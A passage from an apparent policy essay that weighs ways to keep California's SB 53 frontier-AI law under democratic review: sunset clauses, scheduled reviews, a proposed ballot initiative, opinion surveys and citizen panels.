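A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it, so those who want to keep the law must win a vote, rather than those who want to repeal it. This is attractive when the law restricts other lawmakers, as the three-year freeze on state laws in June's federal draft would, but risky when it restricts companies. If SB 53 expired during a political deadlock, developers would return to voluntary promises, and opponents could demand concessions in exchange for renewal.

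A narrower sunset would avoid much of this. The Legislature could keep the duties in place but require a new vote every few years on the numbers, such as 10^26 operations or 50 deaths. If it failed to vote, the existing numbers might stay in force, which would weaken the incentive to act. Alternatively, the department's latest recommendation might take effect, which would give officials more power than legislators were willing to grant in 2025.

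Scheduled reviews take fewer resources and already exist, but their value depends on what they cover and whether anyone must respond to them. California could add the list of catastrophic risks to its yearly review, reopen the comment period after a serious incident, and require the Legislature to vote on the recommendations. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must also publish yearly figures on the incidents it has reviewed. These figures could be useful evidence, but they will not identify individual companies, and few incidents are serious enough that developers must report them.

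Voters in California can also bypass the Legislature. In January 2026 the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) described a proposed ballot initiative that would create an independent California AI Safety Commission with authority to regulate frontier AI companies. The public votes directly on an initiative, but its sponsors write the text. An initiative can also fix judgments more firmly than a statute passed by the Legislature, because the Legislature generally cannot amend a law that voters passed unless the initiative allows it or voters approve the change.

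Opinion surveys are easier to organise but less informative. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), roughly three in four Californians said in a Carnegie survey in the spring of 2026 that government should require testing of advanced models. The survey took place before the July attack, so the demand for stronger rules did not begin with the attack. But a survey question about testing cannot measure how much risk people would accept after hearing the drawbacks of a stricter rule.

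A citizen panel is better suited to that question. Organisers choose perhaps a hundred residents by lot, pay them for their time, let them question experts with opposing views over several weekends, and ask for recommendations. In Ireland, the advice of such an assembly led to the 2018 referendum on abortion. A panel on AI could decide which harms belong on the list, and whether a developer should have to prove a model safe before release or critics should have to prove it dangerous. Its members would not need to design a laboratory trial.

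The EU Code goes a small way in this direction by suggesting "lay interviews, surveys, community consultations" among the methods a provider may use to gather information about a risk. The provider chooses whether to use them, whom to ask and what to do with the answers. A public panel would avoid those problems, but whoever selects the experts and writes the briefing papers can influence the result, and a hundred Californians cannot speak for everyone a catastrophe might affect.

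Panels also fail when officials ignore their recommendations. A law could require the Department of Technology to respond publicly to each recommendation, and the Legislature to vote on any that the department rejected. The panel still would not make the rules, but someone voters can remove from office would have to explain a refusal.
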